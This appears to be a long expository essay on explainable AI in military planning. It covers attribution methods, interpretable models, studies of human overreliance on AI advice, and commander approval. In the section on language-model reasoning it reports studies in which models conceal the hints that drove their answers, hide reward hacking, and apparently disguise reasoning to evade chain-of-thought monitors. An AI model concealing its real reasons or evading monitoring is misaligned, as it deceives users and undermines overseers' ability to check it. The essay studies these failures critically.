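DARPA's programme tried to get explanations from systems of this kind. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say its aim was AI whose models and decisions users can understand and "appropriately trust". Eleven teams began work on explainable systems in May 2017, and another studied the psychology of explanation. By the time it ended in 2021, the programme had produced a public collection of software and papers and many user studies, with about 12,700 participants. Turek, the programme's last manager, picks out two of its projects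 in the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*. One is a Carnegie Mellon tool that helps people find image classifiers sabotaged during training, and the other is a Rutgers method that explains a diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar scans.

The programme did not find a general method. The psychologists were supposed to build a computational model of how explanation works but had to settle for a descriptive one. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many agents trained by reinforcement learning looked impressive but were "extremely brittle" and did not lend themselves to explanation. This matters for learned planning tools because, if a small change in the situation makes an agent behave quite differently, there may be no stable rule for an explanation to report. In that case, the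 failure to explain the agent is a warning that it may be unreliable.

### Estimating what an opaque model responded to

When nobody can read a model's formula, engineers can still experiment on it from outside. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. One of the best-known methods, SHAP, borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, a set of ordinary values for all the inputs, and swaps in the real values one at a time:

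share of input i = average, over all orders, of (output once i is in − output just before)

Three inputs have six possible orders, but fifty have far too many to try, so the software samples some of them or uses a shortcut. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.

The order makes no difference in a weighted sum, and each share is the weight multiplied by the difference between the real and baseline values. We can therefore check by hand what SHAP would display for Route B after the counting error. The table uses two baselines: the average of the three routes, and an invented desert route with three expected deaths, no birds and seven hours of driving.

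| Baseline | Soldiers | Wildlife | Hours | Total change | Route B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three routes (score 890) | +200 | −383 | +3 | −180 | 710 |
| Desert route (score 370) | +300 | +40 | 0 | +340 | 710 |

With the average as baseline, the birds are the main point in Route B's favour. With the desert route as baseline, casualties dominate and wildlife counts slightly against B. An officer who saw only this second chart would not realise that birds had decided the choice between A and B. The arithmetic is correct in both charts, but the second explains why Route B scores worse than the desert route, which is not the comparison the officer needs. If the software took Route A as the baseline, the shares would be +400, −760 and +10, the same as in the breakdown. So these charts are hard to interpret unless they state their baseline, and no choice of baseline would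 reveal that the count of birds was wrong.

Learned models add another difficulty, because an officer can misread even an accurate explanation. The route planner trained on peacetime exercises avoids marshes because range rules once kept vehicles away from nests. An accurate attribution would show that marshland influenced the route. An officer would naturally assume that the planner was avoiding soft ground, and would approve.

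A related method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that such tools blur the line between correlation and cause, and that they can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. Suppose, for example, that intelligence reports exaggerate enemy artillery on days of heavy radio traffic, and that a model has learned to correct for this by lowering its casualty estimate on those days. The tool will then attribute a large share of the estimate to radio traffic, although traffic has no connection with how many soldiers die. The chart describes the model correctly, but a commander who takes it as a description of the battlefield will be misled.

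### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that if a simplified explanation agreed with the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. If it does not, it is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a survey of both approaches, had already noted that such an explanation can be added to whichever model performs best but "inherently differs from the way the AI system actually operates".

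The same survey discusses GA²Ms, a class of interpretable models that learn a separate curve for each input and a few surfaces for pairs of inputs, then add up the values. A planning model of this type might have one curve for expected casualties, one for travel time and one for the share of the route that crosses marshland. An officer could look at the marshland curve, see a steep penalty from the first hundred metres and ask whether the vehicles really were that bad in mud. The curve would not prove that nesting rules caused the penalty, but the officer would know to investigate it.

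The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Mohan (2022) states this as fact in *Managing Expectations*, a brief on military uses of explainable AI, and calls the more explainable systems "by default, low-performing". DARPA's programme started from a similar assumption. But the chart Turek uses to show the trade-off, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, is labelled "notional", meaning that it illustrates the idea and does not plot measurements.

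Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful, well-organised figures. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used in American courts. Turek describes guided zoom, a technique from Berkeley that compares the parts of an image that led to a classification with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and corrects some of its mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. This shows that methods devised for explanation can improve an opaque network, but not that a readable model could replace one. Rudin's position is much harder to defend for tasks such as recognising a gun under a camouflage net.

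Choosing a route is closer to the problems where Rudin's argument is strongest. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation for planning flights through enemy air defences. The learned planner typically did worse, which they did not find surprising because optimisation is designed for well-defined problems. But it coped better with changes such as a new threat appearing mid-flight, and could help a headquarters send a revised plan in seconds instead of minutes. They suggest using it for an immediate response and using the time gained to make a better plan with conventional methods.

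If the same holds on the ground, an army planning tomorrow's march would lose little or nothing by insisting on a readable optimiser, though insisting on one during an ambush might lead to deaths. The accuracy argument therefore gives little support to opaque tools in deliberate planning, when a commander has the most time to read an explanation.

Rudin's remedy would not have helped in the marsh, however, because that tool was interpretable all along.

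### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model asked to justify Route B might write that the route keeps to a firm road, avoids a marsh where vehicles could bog down and protects a sensitive habitat. Each statement could be true without having influenced the choice. The justification would probably hide the counting error too, since a model given the figure of 800 pairs, with no obvious sign that it is wrong, may well repeat it as fact.

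Reasoning models seem to offer something better. Before they answer, they write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which a person or another program can read. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether this chain reports what produced the answer, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their study and builds on it. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has presumably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer, on the whole, than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length is no sign that it is faithful.

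Rewarding correct answers during training reduced the problem modestly, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led the models to exploit hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 mostly academic questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The hints led the models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They mentioned the answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor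 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

The figure for the professor should concern a headquarters most. Staff officers often know which plan their general prefers, and one of them may well mention it when typing the request. If planning resembled these quizzes, a model that followed the general's preference would omit that preference from its stated reasons nearly half the time, and its advice would look like independent support.

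The 69.7% doesn't show that models have become more candid since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, but Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the model more likely to mention them. The figure also depends on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for tell-tale phrases classed 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the answer depended on the hint, judged 69.7% faithful. A vendor of Qwen3.5-27B could quote 98.9% using the panel's method or 68.3% using Claude's.

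Young's most troubling result for a commander is that the models acknowledged the hint far more often in their working than in the answer, which is the part a commander normally reads. By a count of keywords, the rates were about 87.5% in the working and 28.6% in the answer. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the counting alone. An army that wants the fuller account would have to store the working and give somebody time to read it.

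*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether the steps in a model's chain of thought affect its answer, while *Lie to Me* and Anthropic's study test whether the chain leaves out something that mattered. The 2026 study deletes one sentence of reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changes, presents each sentence alone, and shuffles the order. It covered sixteen leading models on school mathematics and on judging whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the study calls such reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did much better, which the study attributes to reinforcement learning. Grok-4 scored 1.4% on the sentiment task in its reasoning mode, lower than with reasoning turned off.

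Calling the written steps "decorative" may be too harsh, because a model that can do a sum without writing it down may still write an accurate account of it. Comparing three routes through a defended area is also harder than school mathematics, so the answer may depend more on the written steps. But DeepSeek-R1's answers did depend on its written steps, and even on Young's more generous figure it failed to mention a quarter of the hints that changed its answer. Written reasoning can therefore contribute to an answer and still omit the consideration that decided it. The deletion test needs only ordinary access to a model and costs one or two dollars per model and task, so an army could run it on its own planning questions before relying on anyone else's results.

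The written reasoning of the newest models may be even less informative. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*), meaning that observers are less able to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra is more likely than earlier models to conceal or disguise its reasoning, although it cannot yet do so consistently on more complicated problems.

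OpenAI says that the findings come largely from tests in which its researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. The findings still show that Astra's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its predecessor's was, but they don't show that a staff officer who asks it about routes will receive disguised reasons. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding this model's successor even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, so the trend seems to be continuing.

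Besides concealing its reasoning, a model may simply have less need to write it down. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that recent ones increasingly solve hard problems without recording the intermediate steps. The causes included greater ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to check, but it uses more computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before producing any words. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. An army that buys its language model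 from a commercial supplier would receive such a change with the next update, and the explanations on the commander's screen might look just as good as before.

One way around the problem is to keep the language model from making the choice. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a short computer program and the program works out the answer, so the steps shown are the ones that produced the result. In the marsh, a language model could turn the commander's guidance into three weights, an optimiser could rank the routes and ordinary code could print the breakdown. An officer would still have to check the feed and the translation, since a sentence about protected species might become a weight of 1 or of 10. But both checks would involve numbers, which a staff knows how to check. Young points out that the method does not extend to open-ended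 reasoning that nobody can reduce to a program, which probably includes deciding whether the battalion should be marching to that town at all.

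## Whether explanations improve the decision

Even a faithful explanation may not improve the decision, because the commander may ignore it, misread it or simply find it reassuring. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, showing only some of them the reasons for it, and counting how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance).

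### Reasons that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight early studies that seemed to show that explanations help, and found that in every one the software did better alone than with a person. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the software 87%, and people using the software 75%. When the software is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their scores, even if they understand nothing.

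Bansal and colleagues therefore designed a test using examples on which the software was about as accurate as people, so that blindly agreeing with it would not improve results. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for money, and gave each of them one of three jobs: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the software's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had influenced the software, and for the admission test questions it was a short argument written by a person.

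On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the software 84%. People who saw the recommendation and the confidence figure scored 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the software was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the software's mistakes there. In a pilot study, the harm was smaller when the software also highlighted evidence for the other answer, which gives some support for letting a commander ask "Why not A?" All the assisted participants saw a confidence figure, so the experiment does not show what reasons add to a recommendation given alone.

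*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). For the second comparison, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

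Explanations from the software made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus on something else. However, the experiments varied enormously in task and design, so an overall average could easily hide a type of explanation that works.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found such a type of explanation using a route-finding task. Over five studies, 731 crowd workers looked at mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot.

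In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it made participants less likely to follow wrong advice. Another 170 people received the same path as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right". They followed wrong advice about as often as people who received no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. The list contained all the information in the highlighted path, but it took much more effort to follow.

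Two further changes had the expected effects. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the wrong advice. When the researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, overreliance fell among 114 participants, whether or not they saw an explanation. Fifteen people is a very small group, and Vasconcelos and colleagues report most differences as coefficients in a statistical model, which show an effect's direction more clearly than its practical size.

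They conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In simplified form, a person checks when:

minutes the check takes < (chance that the advice is wrong) × (minutes worth spending to avoid the mistake)

Suppose an officer believes that a planning tool is wrong once in a hundred times, and would give ten hours of work to avoid sending the battalion down the wrong road. Checking the tool's advice is then worth at most 600 ÷ 100, or 6 minutes. The officer will study a display that takes five minutes to check but will not repeat the staff's full comparison, which takes most of a day, so an explanation that takes that long to check changes nothing. If the officer believed that the tool was wrong once in ten times, an hour's checking would seem worthwhile. The more reliable a tool appears, the quicker its explanations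 must be to check if anybody is going to check them.

The formula also suggests how an explanation can do harm. If the officer reads fluent reasons and concludes that the tool is wrong only once in three hundred times, the limit falls to two minutes and the officer skips the five-minute check. This could account for what Bansal and colleagues saw, although they did not test it. Reading a beer review takes about 17 seconds, so highlighting a few words saves hardly any effort, but the highlights may still make the software look competent.

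In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) take the stricter view that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A march plan can be only partly verified. An officer can measure a road on a map in a minute or two, but nobody can verify an estimate of six deaths before the battalion has marched.

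### Advice from language models

Newer experiments test reasons written in ordinary language, which is how a language model would justify a course of action. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice based on several kinds of data, with or without a written rationale. The rationale raised the share who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it without a rationale and 37.7% with one, not a significant change. Overall, the share of appropriate decisions rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

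The improvement is still worth having. A commander who rejects a good route may also lose soldiers, and if a tool is usually right, persuading people to follow it will help them on average. But persuasion would not have helped in the marsh, where the tool was wrong. With or without a rationale, people in the experiment followed wrong advice about three times in five. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found even less benefit. Written and visual explanations both brought people's reliance slightly closer to the AI's correctness, but neither change was statistically significant.

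A larger body of evidence looks more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and this time the improvement was greater in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

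That result cannot settle whether explanations improve decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues say their analysis is exploratory and does not establish causes, since experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. They also made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. More importantly, the improvement is over people working alone. If the AI is better than the people, an explanation that merely persuades them to follow it will produce the same improvement, as it did in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised. Where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, people using it still did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

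Written reasons may also discourage the questions that would expose a mistake. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations and sources can make users of a language model less willing to ask follow-up questions. A commander who has read a sensible paragraph in favour of Route B may not think to ask about Route A.

### Convoys, maps and the marsh

Several experiments have tested explanations in military route planning. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and keeping in contact with their command. A route-planning program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, about a third of them wrong, and participants decided which to accept. The researchers varied how much of the program's reasoning participants could see.

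More reasoning was not always better. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, studied participants' eye movements as well as their decisions. They concluded that people who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, and that those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed by it. Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, reviewed five such studies, including earlier ones by the same team, and found that information about a program's reasoning generally brought some improvement. The convoy participants could check some of the reasoning because they had icons on a map and messages from a commander to compare with the program's suggestions. They also had other work to do, as a headquarters would, and reading each extra line on the screen took attention away from it.

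The useful display for the battalion at the marsh is therefore a short one whose contents an officer can compare with other information. The table below lists four things the screen might show after the wildlife feed starts counting individual birds.

| On the screen | How an officer could check it | What the check would show |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths: 2 on Route A, 6 on Route B | Mark the known enemy guns and their range on the map | B is within range, so the greater danger is real |
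| Breeding pairs lost on Route A: 800 | Look at a survey or yesterday's figure | The number has doubled overnight |
| Hours: 6 on Route A, 7 on Route B | Measure the roads and divide by the vehicles' speed | Both figures are about right |
| "Route B follows a firm road and protects a sensitive habitat" | Look at the map | Both statements are true |

The first three rows form a consequence table, and an officer could probably check them in minutes. The exact casualty figures would remain uncertain, but the officer could confirm from the map which road is more dangerous. The sentence in the last row is also easy to check, but this makes it misleading, because it would read the same and pass every check even if Route B were a bad choice. In the maze, by contrast, a wrong answer always produced a path through a wall, so anyone who traced the path would find the mistake.

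A paragraph that contained the figures for deaths, pairs and hours would be as checkable as the table, but slower to use, as the written directions were in the maze. A more detailed breakdown is not always safer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, giving people separate advice for each kind of data, instead of one combined recommendation, made them less likely to override wrong advice.

The International Committee of the Red Cross makes similar demands in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned on military decision support. It wants users to be able to "understand and challenge" a system's output, to compare it with another source, and to have enough time to deliberate. Its observations mainly concern decisions to use force, but all three demands also make sense for a march. The second is the easiest to overlook, because the army has to supply the survey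 itself, whereas an explanation can come with the vendor's software.

### Deciding before looking

Designers can also change the order in which people see information. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

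Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions on 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two groups saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was unsure. In the forcing versions, people had to answer first and could then revise, or had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The results for identifying the ingredient were:

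| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

People's chance of being right when the AI was wrong more than tripled when they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have lost nearly as much accuracy on the questions where the AI was right. All the assisted participants could see an explanation, so the experiment compares ways of presenting explanations and cannot show whether having one is better than having none.

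Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. Average trust and preference did not differ significantly, but participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. User satisfaction would therefore be a bad way for an army to choose between displays. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved the complete decision (choosing both the ingredient and its replacement) only for people who enjoy mental effort, from 2% correct to 11%.

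The designs can differ in value to a commander even when their overall accuracy is equal. The experiment weighted all mistakes equally, but following bad advice in the marsh would lead to four expected deaths, while rejecting good advice might lose only an hour. With stakes like these, an army should accept some extra hesitation over good advice to catch more bad advice.

The operations officer could take a few minutes to mark a preferred route on the map, with a sentence of reasons, before the software shows its own. Most officers would presumably mark Route A, which is shorter and safer, so a recommendation of Route B would surprise them and call for an explanation. This method would work less well for a division with hundreds of units, because nobody can form a sensible first opinion of such a plan in a few minutes, and doing the full staff work first would use up the hours the software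 was supposed to save.

### Volunteers and commanders

Crowd workers paid five cents for each beer review they judge correctly are a poor substitute for a colonel with twenty years' experience, a staff and responsibility for several hundred lives. The evidence on how much this difference matters is mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference, but in *AutoAnalysis* crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants. The percentages in these experiments are therefore unlikely to hold in a headquarters.

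Wrong AI advice can still mislead experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which a supposed AI gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

An officer's rank probably matters less than whether the officer knows the problem better than the software does. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the software 73% and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and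 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the software. An officer who has driven both roads knows the problem better than the software does, but one who receives a computer's timetable for an entire division probably does not.

The stakes should make commanders more careful than volunteers, since even a 50-cent bonus reduced overreliance in the mazes, but shortage of time should make them less careful. The account that ties overreliance to the effort of checking is likely to carry over, because it depends on limited time and attention, and a headquarters in war has less of both than somebody solving mazes at home. The tendency of reasons to increase acceptance will probably carry over too, though the size of the effect is unknown. Users' dislike of forcing designs matters less, because an army can order its officers to use them. But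 a staff that already adds "throwaways" to its list of options, as Brender complained, could fill in a first choice just as mechanically, without thinking.

A more basic difference is that the laboratory tasks had known correct answers, whereas part of the commander's decision has none. Telling a commander that Route B is expected to kill four more soldiers but spare several hundred nests may help to reveal an error, but it also supplies facts for a judgement that the commander has to make. Accuracy scores do not measure that benefit. The disappointing results are therefore good evidence against relying on explanations to catch a tool's mistakes, but much weaker evidence against requiring the tool to show the expected harm from each route.

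## Approval by a commander: what it catches and what it misses

Armies also have a safeguard that doesn't depend on explanations. Staff planning already requires approval from a human in the loop. For weapons, a 2023 U.S. Defense Department directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

The rule specifies who must approve, but not what that person must know first. A commander who saw only "Route B" and pressed a button would have complied with the rule, and the battalion would still have driven within range of the enemy's guns. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Military Times reports that the witnesses spoke mainly about targets, but her objection applies equally to routes.

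### Why commanders approve trade-offs they have not seen

The most obvious reason is lack of time. Mysyshyn told the hearing, held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Faster software also produces more recommendations to approve. An officer with 200 to get through in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. If checking a table of consequences takes five minutes, the officer can check at most 120 and must approve or reject the other 80 without checking them.

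Commanders also fear being slower than the enemy, and their superiors encourage that fear. The Pentagon listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among the aims of its 2023 AI strategy, and in its 2026 strategy it calls for an "AI-first" force with procedures redesigned around the technology. The fear is reasonable, because a battalion that spends an hour looking for a better route may reach the town after the enemy does. But an officer under pressure will tend to check less, because everybody notices a delay and a bad trade-off may never be discovered.

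Automation bias makes this worse. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine did not flag (an error of omission). Approving Route B although the map shows enemy guns beside the road would be the first kind of error. Failing to notice that the wildlife count had doubled, because no warning appeared, would be the second. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automatic identification of aircraft failed and three people died. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings.

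People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The paper also cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Users of a good system therefore get less practice in doubting it.

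Another reason is that the people who used to do the checking may be gone. According to Kahn and colleagues, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. This doesn't show that anyone lost a post or that the work became less careful. But needing so many fewer people gives an army a strong reason to cut posts, and if an officer's post is cut, the commander can't ask him why he expected four casualties instead of seven.

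The tool has also narrowed the options before the commander sees them. In the marsh example, it never shows Route C because no set of weights ranks that route first. A commander who dislikes Route B can refuse it, but must then find an alternative without help and probably in a hurry. Even a list of three options may not help if the software generated all three from the same faulty bird count.

There is less evidence about training that rewards compliance. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would blame this on the senior officers who wrote the procedures rather than on the user's bias. An exercise that scored staffs mainly on speed could teach them to do the same without written instructions.

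### How often people follow wrong advice

Recent experiments suggest that wrong advice from a chatbot strongly affects people's answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a study from the Wharton business school, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People answered about 46% of the puzzles correctly without the chatbot, 71% with it when its advice was right, and 31% when its advice was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident, even when its advice had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

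Reporters usually quote the finding that people followed wrong advice 80% of the time. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw explains that this figure comes from the first experiment and covers only cases where people had opened the chat. They opened it on more than half of the puzzles, presumably the ones they found harder. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is therefore a better measure of the overall damage. But planning software displays its recommendation whether or not the commander asks, so a commander may be more like the people who had opened the chat.

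Wrong advice still reduced accuracy when Shaw and Nave added time pressure in their second experiment, and when they paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing in the third, although these changes raised or lowered accuracy in general. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another study, in which payment raised the accuracy of people with AI advice only from 9% to 16%, against 27% for people without AI. The share willing to admit that they did not know rose from 3% to 8%, against 44% without AI. Willingness to admit this may matter more to an army than accuracy, since a commander who admits to not knowing which route is better will send the plan back to the staff.

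Neither study was about war. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, tested 9,000 adults on a military task, with 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

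People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that people at the bottom of it switched 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those at the top 16%. They suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and people who know more learn its limits. If officers are similar, a short course on AI could make them more likely to follow its advice than no course would.

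These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, which are a good use of the advice. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. With AI advice, those who got all five right switched about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Commanders would probably also rely more on the advice when they know less about the problem.

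### Cadets and officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed and the civilians in 9.0%, but those trials include ones where the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled, at an estimated 8.3% against 18.2% for the civilians.

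The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This conclusion looks doubtful. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials suggests that the rejection rates include trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the AI. Somebody who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. There were probably many such cases, since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

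The comparison also can't show that military training made the difference, because the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and only 45% of the cadets invited took part. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. In the experiment, this label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it would have made wrong advice more persuasive too. The result is therefore less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest when they call it a sign of well-judged trust, although it would be sensible to trust a tested system more in real life. A vendor's claim that its planning tool is "extensively tested" could make a headquarters more likely to accept wrong advice in the same way.

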